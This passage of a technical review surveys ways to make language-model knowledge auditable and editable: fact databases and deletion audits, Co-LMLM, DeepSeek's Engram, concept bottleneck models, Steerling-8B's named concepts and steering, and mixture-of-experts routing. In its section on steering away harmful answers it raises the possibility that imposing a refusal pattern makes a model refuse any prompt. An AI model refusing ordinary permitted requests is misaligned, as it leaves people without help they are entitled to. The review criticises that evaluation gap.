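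This is an advantage over changing the weights, but TOFU is a favorable test for the method. The authors in its questions are fictional, so Llama could not have learned about them before the experiment. The researchers also built the database entries from the test's own questions and answers, so they knew which ones to delete. Llama's knowledge of real authors came from ordinary training and was stored in its weights, so no change to the database could remove it.

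### One deletion under three conditions

If a model still gives a deleted answer, TOFU's scores don't show whether it came from the weights or from another database entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the two by asking the 382-million-parameter LMLM the same questions in three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
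- DEL-ON: the auditors have deleted the fact, including versions under other known names, but lookups still work.
- DEL-OFF: the auditors have made the same deletion and switched lookups off.

Let $f$ be a fact with the correct answer $o$, and let $Y(f, c)$ be the model's answer in condition $c$. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two scores then describe each deletion:

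$$L(f) = \mathbb{I}\big[Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) = o\big]$$

$$R(f) = \mathbb{I}\big[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{ and } \ Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o\big]$$

$L$ records leakage from the weights, and $R$ records answers that the model recovers only by looking something up.

One example is the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. In the FULL condition, the lookup should find the entry "United States, Capital" and return the right city. The auditors then delete that entry and its aliases. One of their databases also contains "Government of United States, Seat of Government", with the value Washington, D.C. The deletion procedure does not remove this entry because its subject and relation are not aliases of the originals. In DEL-ON it is the closest match, so the program returns it and the model still answers "Washington, D.C." In DEL-OFF the model receives no entry and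 fails to give the answer. So $L = 0$ and $R = 1$, which means the fact survived in the database.

In another of their databases, the closest remaining entry was "United States, Largest City", and the model named New York City as the capital. Both scores are then 0, which counts as successful forgetting, although a user would get a false answer instead of "unknown".

Raeesi and Roed used the database that Zhao and colleagues had released and twelve small ones of their own about countries, politicians and sports, four for each subject. The Base version stores each fact once, and Alias stores it under alternative names. Noise adds differently worded entries with the same answer, and Collision adds similar entries with different answers. They asked about each fact in six ways, such as a direct question or an unfinished sentence. This produced 12,228 combinations of a deleted fact and a prompt,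 of which 600 used the released database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Deleted answers that survived ($L + R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

Leakage from the weights accounted for almost none of this. Without lookups, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14 of the 12,228. The auditors found that when the model still gave a deleted answer, the lookups had almost always returned entries that resembled the deleted one but were not equivalent to it. The wording of the prompt made much less difference than the contents of the database.

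The averages understate how often the model can still give deleted answers. With the Noise database about politicians, the model answered almost no questions correctly even before deletion, so there were almost no correct answers that could survive it. Excluding that database raises the Noise average from 13.6% to about 21%. With the Noise database about countries, the model still gave the deleted answer to 45.6% of direct questions.

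The audited system returned the closest entry even when none reached the similarity threshold of 0.6, which probably made survival more likely. The original design returns "unknown" in that case. Raeesi and Roed did not vary the threshold, so it is not yet clear how many of the surviving and false answers a stricter system would prevent.

The leakage figure may be too low, because an answer counted only if it matched the deleted value exactly, with no extra words. For unfinished sentences about countries in the Base version, with lookups off, the outputs contained on average 18% of the words in the deleted answers, yet the leakage score was zero. Some of that overlap may be chance. But the same trained model correctly completed 38.5% of T-REx sentences without its database under a more generous scoring rule, so the audit does not show that its weights contain almost no facts.

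The database itself needs maintenance. Zhao and colleagues' database has 9.5 million different entities and 8.5 million relationships, which suggests that the annotating model seldom reused a standard label. In a company database built the same way, the model might have recorded the same fact as "main warehouse, Location, Antwerp" from one document and "central depot, Address, Antwerp" from another. If an engineer corrects only the first entry, a later query could still return the second.

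Raeesi and Roed propose two untested remedies. The first deletes every entry within a certain similarity of the target, which would remove the seat of government but might also remove the largest city. The second stores each fact once and makes every alternative name point to that record. This is close to Parnas's principle of information hiding, since it confines a likely change to one place. However, when the fact first enters the database, somebody must recognise that two names refer to the same thing.

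### Free text instead of triples

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the triples with an index of short pieces of text copied from documents, each with a link to its source. The model produces a single marker instead of writing out an entity and a relation, and the program uses the network's activation vector at that marker as the query. The program then inserts the text indexed by the closest vector.

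The model has to learn to produce useful query vectors. For every marked fact in the training text, an annotating model writes a question to which the fact is the answer. Let $a_i$ be the vector at the marker for fact $i$ and $b_i$ the vector for its question. Training reduces

$$-\log \frac{e^{a_i \cdot b_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{a_i \cdot b_k/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when a fact's vector lines up with its own question and not with the others. Feldman and colleagues average this with the same calculation in the other direction, from questions to facts, and add a quarter of the result to the ordinary prediction loss. As in an LMLM, the prediction loss omits the returned text.

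They compared three kinds of model, each with 360 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA covers general trivia, PopQA covers obscure subjects, and SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 |
| LMLM with triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
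| Co-LMLM, database off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 |

A version also trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a high score for so small a model, but SimpleQA is meant to measure the knowledge stored in a model, and this one retrieved facts from an index. It also passed TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, after the researchers deleted the relevant entries.

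A standard model trained on the same web text and given retrieved passages (RAG) scored higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5 against 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 against 54.5), but lower on PopQA and SimpleQA. Giving Co-LMLM the passages raised its scores on all four benchmarks, so the two methods can be combined.

In Co-LMLM, an auditor can read the text that the program inserted and open the document it came from, which a triple doesn't necessarily allow. But the query is a list of numbers, whereas a triple-based LMLM uses a readable query such as "main warehouse, Location". The auditor sees only that "Antwerp" was returned and has to infer from the surrounding text what was looked up.

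Finding entries to change is also harder. The stored text may be just "Antwerp", with no field that names the warehouse. To update the warehouse's location, an engineer would have to search the source documents or send test queries, and could not be sure that they had found every copy. Feldman and colleagues' Wikipedia index has about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million in the triple database they built from the same text. Their largest index has 2.2 billion.

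A variant of Co-LMLM keeps its queries readable by writing out a question in words before each lookup. Trained on the same annotated text, it scored 15.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 for Co-LMLM, and 7.5 on SimpleQA, compared with 21.7. Forming each query took about 29 milliseconds instead of 2. These results suggest that an auditor who insists on readable queries gives up a good deal of accuracy, though part of the difference may come from the separate, ready-made program that the variant used to turn questions into vectors.

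The readable results do help diagnose errors. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, and the model got 45 wrong. In 32 cases the lookup had returned the wrong text, in 12 the model had not looked up the relevant fact, and in only one case it had misused the right text. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it retrieved Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, so the error was partly due to an ambiguous question.

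Some facts can still enter the weights because the annotations are imperfect. In a sample, the annotating models missed only 19 of 723 facts, but about a quarter of their annotations had some fault. Some questions revealed a fact that appeared later in the document, which exposes the model to information that the masking is supposed to hide.

Replacing the language model may be the largest maintenance problem. The index's vectors come from the network's activations, so they fit only that network. If the company switched models, it would have to rebuild the index by running all its documents through the new one. Even fine-tuning could shift the activations, and Feldman and colleagues list adapting the index afterwards as an open problem. A database of triples in ordinary words depends less on the model that queries it.

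### A separate memory that nobody can read

The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed Engram, a lookup memory with a different purpose. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram stores learned vectors for short sequences of words. At two layers of the network, it takes the last two and the last three tokens and turns each sequence into row numbers using several fixed calculations called hash functions. It reads those rows from large tables and joins them into one vector.

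The same words can mean different things in different sentences, so the network then decides how much of the result to use. It computes a gate between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the current activation vector, $k$ is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, $d$ is their length, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both vectors are first rescaled to a standard size. If the retrieved rows don't fit the context, the gate moves towards 0 and the network largely ignores them.

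Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks (experts) and uses only some of them on each token. They removed 17 of the 72 experts and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram, keeping the total at 26.7 billion. After training on 262 billion tokens, the model with Engram scored 60.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 57.4 for the original.

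Its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose even more, from 50.9 to 55.9, while its PopQA score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4. Engram therefore does more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses its first layers to assemble familiar phrases, and can need six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. With Engram supplying such phrases, the fifth layer's activations resembled those of about the twelfth layer in the original model, which leaves more layers for other work.

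Engram can also keep its table in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. A table with 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

The company still can't edit this memory in the way it needs. An engineer can calculate exactly which rows the phrase "main warehouse" uses, but each row is a list of numbers with no stated meaning. Different phrases can also share a row because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Changing a row to update the warehouse's location could therefore affect unrelated phrases, the same problem that arises when ROME and MEMIT edit ordinary weights. Feldman and colleagues accordingly class Engram with memories that people cannot directly inspect or edit.

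### Scale, rules and consequences

Engram has run in models with up to 39.5 billion parameters. The readable designs are far smaller. Those trained from scratch have at most 382 million parameters, and both groups of researchers leave larger models to future work. Larger models could make better use of lookups, but they also memorise more easily, and it is uncertain whether masking would still keep facts out of their weights. Annotation also adds computation, since Zhao and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model over the whole training text to annotate it for a 382-million-parameter model. Lookups slow both training and use.

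Some of what a company knows does not fit into triples. The approval rule could become "purchase above €5,000, Approvals required, 2", but the model would still have to recognize that the rule covers a €7,000 order and then apply it. Facts that change are also difficult, because the assistant still needs the old address for questions about last year, so the database must record when each fact was valid. Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions and answers instead of triples, but worried that the annotating model would invent facts. Co-LMLM reduces that risk by copying its entries word for word from the source. It can also store phrases that would not fit in a triple, although each entry is still a short answer to a single question.

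Changing one fact also doesn't update the facts that depend on it. If the database separately lists the driver's collection address, the delivery time to Brussels and the nearest port, updating the warehouse's location leaves all three unchanged. Cohen and colleagues found that weight editing has great difficulty with these ripple effects, and a database has the same problem. The assistant could work out some consequences from the new location, but Zhao and colleagues place questions that need multi-step reasoning outside their method's current scope, and Raeesi and Roed audited only single facts.

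Database designers have long handled this by storing only the basic fact and calculating the rest. The collection point could be a rule, "the driver collects from wherever the main warehouse is", which a solver applies whenever someone asks. The move to Ghent would then require one change, provided the designers had identified the dependency beforehand and the assistant consulted the rule instead of an old copy of the address.

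## Making each prediction pass through named concepts

An auditor can see which address the assistant looked up in a database, but many answers involve no lookup. If the assistant advises against paying an order, its reasons may exist only as activations that nobody can read. Some researchers therefore build networks whose final step computes the prediction from named quantities.

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network scores the input on each concept in a list written by people. Another part computes the answer using only those scores. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

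### Correcting a concept

Suppose such a network reads scanned purchase orders and scores two concepts between 0 and 1: "two approvals" ($a$) and "blocked supplier" ($b$). From training, its final part has learned to compute

$$s = 10a - 5b - 8$$

and to recommend payment if $s$ is positive. For one order the network reports $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.1$, so $s = 1.0$ and it recommends payment. A clerk who knows that the company has blocked this supplier sets $b$ to 1. The total drops to −3.5 and the recommendation changes, with no retraining.

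This works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) described leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information that helps predict the answer. Suppose managers in the training data usually paid head-office orders and held back branch orders. The network could learn to give "two approvals" a score of 0.95 on a head-office order and 0.75 on a branch order, even when both have two approvals. An auditor would read either score as "yes", but a branch order from an unblocked supplier gets $7.5 - 0.5 - 8 = -1.0$, so the network recommends against payment.

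If the clerk checks the approvals, finds both and sets $a$ to 1, the total rises to 1.5 and the network recommends payment. The clerk means only to confirm what the network already reported, but the correction also erases the hidden information about the branch. This leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, which gives a symbol the wrong meaning, because a leaking concept can have the right meaning and also carry a second one.

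Leakage reduces training error when the list of concepts omits something that predicts the answer. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the final part on the human labels instead of the network's own scores. During training, that part receives only zeros and ones, so it can't learn to treat 0.75 and 0.95 differently. The drawback is that it isn't trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

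### Naming the concepts in a trillion tokens

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens on any subject, so it needs more than the two concepts that might be enough for a payment decision. Sun and colleagues adapted the design in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (CB-LLM, 2025). They used ChatGPT to propose concepts for particular datasets, such as film reviews and news stories, and reported classification accuracy close to that of ordinary models. For generating text, they added a second channel with no named concepts, because no short list of concepts covers everything that fluent text requires.

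The company Guide Labs has taken the idea much further with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company trained it from scratch with tens of thousands of named concepts. They consider CB-LLM's concept sets too narrow for a general model, so they built their own with a system called Atlas:

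1. A language model read 44 million short chunks of text and attached 10 to 15 free-form tags to each, describing its subject, purpose and tone.
2. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model scored the clusters for coherence, and those that failed were dropped. It then named the others, and further passes merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller network learned from the tagged chunks to recognise the concepts in any text, and labelled the training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

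The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are subjects, and the others include about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 labels relevant to AI alignment. The labels are approximate. A language model rated how clearly each concept was present in its chunk, from 1 to 5. The concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, and the trained network's predictions averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or more as a success, although a 2 on their scale means "weakly present".

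They also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw the words unusually common in text with that label and tried to name the concept. The annotators judged the words clearly recognisable in 55% of responses and noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other annotators had written. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every name.

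Atlas had an advantage, since it wrote its names from the tags while the annotators had only word lists. More importantly, this study tests names for groups of texts and does not examine Steerling's activations. An auditor also needs to know that a concept's score rises when the concept is present. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release announcement, Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text. An AUC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

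### One token's score, term by term

Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, instead of always writing the next token. This makes it a diffusion language model, but the concept module can also be attached to an ordinary one. The module sits after the last transformer layer. It takes the final activation vector $h$ and splits it into three parts:

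$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The named part, $\hat k$, is the sum of the named concepts' learned directions $K_i$, each multiplied by its concept's activation $k_i$, which is between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, $\hat u$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains.

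A token's score is still the product of this vector and the token's own vector, here called $w$, so it splits exactly:

$$\text{score} = \hat k\cdot w + \hat u\cdot w + \varepsilon\cdot w$$

In a toy two-dimensional model, $h = (1.3, 1.4)$ and the token "signature" has $w = (2, 1)$. Two named concepts and one unnamed concept are active.

| Part | Activation | Direction | Direction · $w$ | Contribution |
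|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Procurement" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| "Formal tone" | 0.5 | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.6 | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 4.0 |

The total equals $h \cdot w$, which is $2.6 + 1.4$. If an engineer sets "Procurement" to zero and holds the other parts fixed, the score of "signature" falls by exactly 2.0. In Steerling, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token, so a person could in principle read the whole list.

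The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. An engineer could get an equally exact sum from any ordinary model by choosing any directions, subtracting them from the last activation vector and calling the rest a residual. As Madsen and colleagues note, keeping the residual means the output layer receives the same vector $h$ as it would without the module. The list is informative only if training has made the model use the named concepts to make its predictions.

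### Four losses and a way around them

Training adds three losses to the usual one, all with equal weight:

- The **language loss** rewards the correct token at each blank position.
- The **concept loss** compares the named activations with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$. If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$.
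- The **reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, which should leave little for the residual.
- The **independence loss** penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't store the same information twice.

Training also sets the residual to zero at random, 10% of the time in the main run and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

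Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage. At first, they always gave the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. They reduced the share of labelled concepts to half during the main run, and to zero during a further 150 billion tokens of training, because labels aren't available when the model is in use. In that last phase, the language loss could again reward hidden information in the named activations. The independence loss wouldn't necessarily reveal this leakage, since it only checks whether the unnamed part repeats the named part.

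The independence loss, where higher values mean more overlap, was also unstable. It rose sharply in the last third of the main run, fell to 1.55 after the further training and rose again to 2.86 after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

The residual was a late addition. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version in which the output layer received only the named and unnamed parts, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in models of about 1 billion parameters. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

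### How much the named concepts explain

To show that the residual does little of the work, Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution":

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot w| + |\hat u\cdot w|}{|\hat k\cdot w| + |\hat u\cdot w| + |\varepsilon\cdot w|}$$

On new text, this averaged 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because a model trained with a residual can learn things it would not have learned without one.

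The measure adds named and unnamed concepts together, which is a problem for auditors. In the toy example it comes to 3.4 out of 4.0, or 85%, of which the named concepts supply 55 percentage points. If the named concepts had supplied 0.2 and the unnamed concept 3.2, the measure would still be 85%, but an auditor could read almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, so the share from named concepts, which matters most for auditing, remains unknown.

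The absolute values can also hide how much of the net score comes from the residual. Suppose that the named part contributes +10, the unnamed part −9 and the residual +3. The score is again 4, and the measure is 19 out of 22, or 86%, although the residual supplies three quarters of the net score.

The unnamed concepts might be readable, but Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of just 50 of the 101,196. The reconstruction loss only measures how closely the concepts add up to the right vector, and no other loss requires an unnamed concept to correspond to one idea.

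The unnamed directions are also very crowded. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 of them from 256 shared directions. By the bound that Shi and colleagues review, they must therefore average at least 394 units of squared overlap with the others, compared with one unit for each direction's own signal. The named concepts can use all 4,096 dimensions, but their overlap must still average at least seven units. Madsen and colleagues say that their module avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction. An engineer can therefore locate each concept's direction, but the directions can still overlap. Allowing only 160 concepts to be active at once reduces the interference.

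### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues tested whether interpretability hurts performance more as models grow. They trained pairs of models, with and without the module, in both the ordinary and diffusion designs. The models had 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. As training computation increased, the loss fell slightly faster with the module in both designs, which would mean that the performance penalty shrinks with scale.

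Part of this is an artefact, as they point out. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and about 4% of Steerling's. The module therefore puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the module's performance penalty does not grow over the range they tested.

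The interpretability measures also improved with scale. Larger models detected concepts better, relied less on the residual and had named directions that pointed more clearly at related words. Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict Steerling's results, although Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. Its loss was 2.72 against a predicted 2.61, and its concept contribution was 87.6% against a predicted 91.5%. Both predictions were optimistic, but they were good for such a large extrapolation.

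Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for base models and on six for instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

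The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of them on average. This is right for the base models, but the average includes two older models that Steerling beats, and OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead of Steerling. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 26% below the others' average.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to choices unrelated to the module, such as including too little mathematics and code in the training data. To measure how much the concepts lower performance at this size, they would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model without them.

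### Adding and subtracting a direction

Each concept has a known direction, so an engineer can try to steer the model towards it. At every blank position, from a chosen layer onwards, the program makes the change

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}$$

where $K_c$ is the concept's direction and $\gamma$ is the strength. It adjusts $\gamma$ so that the largest possible effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. The change takes place inside the transformer, before the concept module, and the remaining layers can respond to it in ways that the exact sum does not predict.

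To suppress a concept, the program makes $\gamma$ negative and also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept favours. It leaves the other tokens alone because subtracting the concept's direction would raise the scores of tokens the concept disfavours. If the direction lines up with "invoice" at +2 and "giraffe" at −1, subtracting it lowers "invoice" by 2 but raises "giraffe" by 1. When Madsen and colleagues tried subtraction with a concept about academic publishing, words such as "breakpoints" became more likely.

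In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model judged the results from 0 to 2. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Steering clearly had an effect, but 0.783 is not strong control on a scale like the one Madsen and colleagues publish, where 1 means the concept is present but weak or indirect.

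Madsen and colleagues tried 72 concepts on a version of the model from late in the main training run. About a third never became active at any strength, apparently because training had never included an added direction. At that stage, describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance between expressing the concept and maintaining text quality than adding a direction did.

They responded by training the model for steering. In four short phases, they added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept. Two extra losses rewarded the model for activating the concept and for giving more probability to words associated with it. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but text quality from 0.989 to 1.139. General abilities hardly changed. The final base model scored 1.247 on the concept and 1.064 on text quality.

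This training is useful for control. However, if an engineer adds the direction for "procurement" and the concept's activation rises, the rise no longer suggests that the model has independently recognised anything, because training rewarded that response.

### Harmful answers before and after

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes two ways to use concepts to prevent harmful answers. An engineer can suppress the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer, or record the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose it on a harmful prompt. In tests on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the public WildGuard dataset, the share that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%.

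The company says this did more than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, not Steerling. The two models may have started with different rates of harmful answers and may respond differently to training. A fair test would fine-tune Steerling on those examples and compare it with the steered version.

Guide Labs doesn't say how many prompts it used or how the method affects harmless ones. The second omission is more serious because imposing the pattern of a refusal could make the model refuse any prompt, and a model that refused every prompt would also give no harmful answers. The company could apply the pattern only to dangerous prompts, but it would need another component to identify them, and the result would depend on that component too. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the approach's reliability.

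Like a program outside the network, suppression can block the payroll skill but can't remove it from the weights.

### What happens before the bottleneck

The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the transformer. Those layers determine which concepts become active, and their weights are as entangled as in any other model. An audit can therefore show that "procurement" raised a word's score, but not why "procurement" was active.

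This matters most for decisions. Suppose the assistant reads two orders for €7,000, one with two approvals and the other with one, and writes "approve" for the first and "reject" for the second. Both answers concern procurement, company policy and formal business writing, so their lists of named concepts could be almost identical. The difference might come from an unnamed concept or the residual, and the model may have compared the approvals many layers earlier. A list made up mostly of subjects is therefore better for showing what a text is about than why the model reached one conclusion rather than another.

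An outside experiment gives some weak evidence of this. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concepts to examine why its answers to questions about symptoms such as headaches became more overconfident when the prompt contained certain examples. Broad concepts about procedures and reasoning changed most, and medical concepts changed less. That may be a correct description, since the examples were meant to change the manner of the answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the concepts that changed along with the behaviour caused it.

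A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises the broader objection that the model might look interpretable without its named concepts affecting its decisions, because training rewards it for matching concept activations to labels. This is too strong as stated, because the named part enters the final sum and changing it changes the scores. But if nobody intervenes, moving an amount from the named part to the residual would leave every output unchanged. The labels could therefore describe the text accurately while the residual carries the information that determines the decision.

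Madsen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They say their guarantee covers particular questions about the output and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable. They also describe the fixed list of subjects and the choice of module as first attempts that later work should improve.

Steerling can also retrieve training data related to an answer. A program averages the model's activations over a passage of the answer, converts the result into the format of a search index and returns the most similar of about 11 billion chunks of training text. Guide Labs has described this as tracing harmful answers to the documents that shaped them. Madsen and colleagues more carefully describe it as measuring similarity, not causation. To show that a document caused an answer, they would need to estimate what the model would have written without training on that document.

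In one of the company's own examples, the texts retrieved for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational include an extract about disproving statements by counterexample. The extract is on a related subject, but it doesn't contain the proof, and nothing suggests that the model learned the proof from it. Retrieval can still help an auditor find suspicious training data, but it can't show that deleting the data would change the model.

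### An independent test on medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct outside test of correcting Steerling through its concepts in *Interpretability without actionability*. They asked the model to assess 400 messages and descriptions of patients, and doctors judged which ones described a hazard that needed action. Steerling recognised 51 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes by overwriting the activations of 20 concepts for each case. They chose concepts whose activations differed between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed.

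Among the 132 hazards in cases that doctors had written, the model had caught 47 and missed 85.

| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from successful cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the hazard concepts to zero left the model with 39 correct detections instead of 47. This intervention was no better than changing concepts at random, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. If these concepts had controlled hazard recognition, setting them to zero should mainly have caused more misses.

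The experiment is a hard test for Steerling in some respects. The model had weak medical ability to begin with, and a program judged its free-text answers by searching for keywords. Basu and colleagues also overwrote activations in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues' main method adds a direction inside the transformer, where later layers can respond. The result from Basu and colleagues is therefore evidence against correcting individual mistakes by editing concept scores, but they did not test how well adding a direction would work on the same cases.

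The same study tried to correct Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model without named concepts. Adding a direction calculated from the trained model's activations corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. The researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, which probably made the results look better than they would on new cases. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that building concepts into a model made its errors easier to correct.

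### Reserving a direction for one concept

Naming a direction does not stop the model from also using it for other purposes. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) shows this in a very small network that compresses colours into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. During training, Fraser and Wielopolski pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first of those numbers. They needed labels for only about 83 of 96,064 examples.

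Subtracting the red direction while the network was running spoiled red and left the other main colours intact. But when Fraser and Wielopolski permanently deleted the weights for that direction, the error for cyan rose by 0.34, about as much as the error for red. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network probably represented it with negative values along the same direction.

They then trained a network with one more number and an extra loss that pushed all colours away from the reserved one, while the labelled reds were still drawn towards it. Deleting the weights now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unchanged. Colours are far simpler than payroll scripts, and the researchers picked their best network from 60 training runs. But the experiment identifies what Steerling's named concepts would need to be removable parts. Training gives each concept a direction, but it would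 also have to keep everything else out of that direction.

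## Training skills and data into removable parts

Fraser and Wielopolski could delete red from their small network because training had kept the other colours out of red's direction. Several groups have tried something similar with language models, reserving a whole block of weights for a single subject, skill or supplier of data. An engineer could then remove the payroll scripts by deleting the block reserved for them.

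### How a mixture of experts routes a token

Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one DeepSeek used to test Engram, already contain separate blocks. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, the experts, and a router, which is a table of weights $W_r$ with one row per expert. For a token with activation vector $x$, the layer computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(p)} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

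The softmax turns scores into probabilities, as it does in a language model's output layer, and only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run. If four experts get 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and $k$ is 2, the output is $0.5E_1(x) + 0.3E_2(x)$. Many designs add a shared expert that runs on every token. The purpose of running only some experts is to let the model have a great many parameters while using few of them at a time.

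Despite their name, most studies have not found that experts divide neatly by subject, with one for chemistry and another for law. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, using only that token's vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that tokens with similar vectors are routed to similar experts, and that the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked for experts that receive many times their usual share of one kind of text, such as code or scientific papers, and found little variation. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the router uses for every subject.

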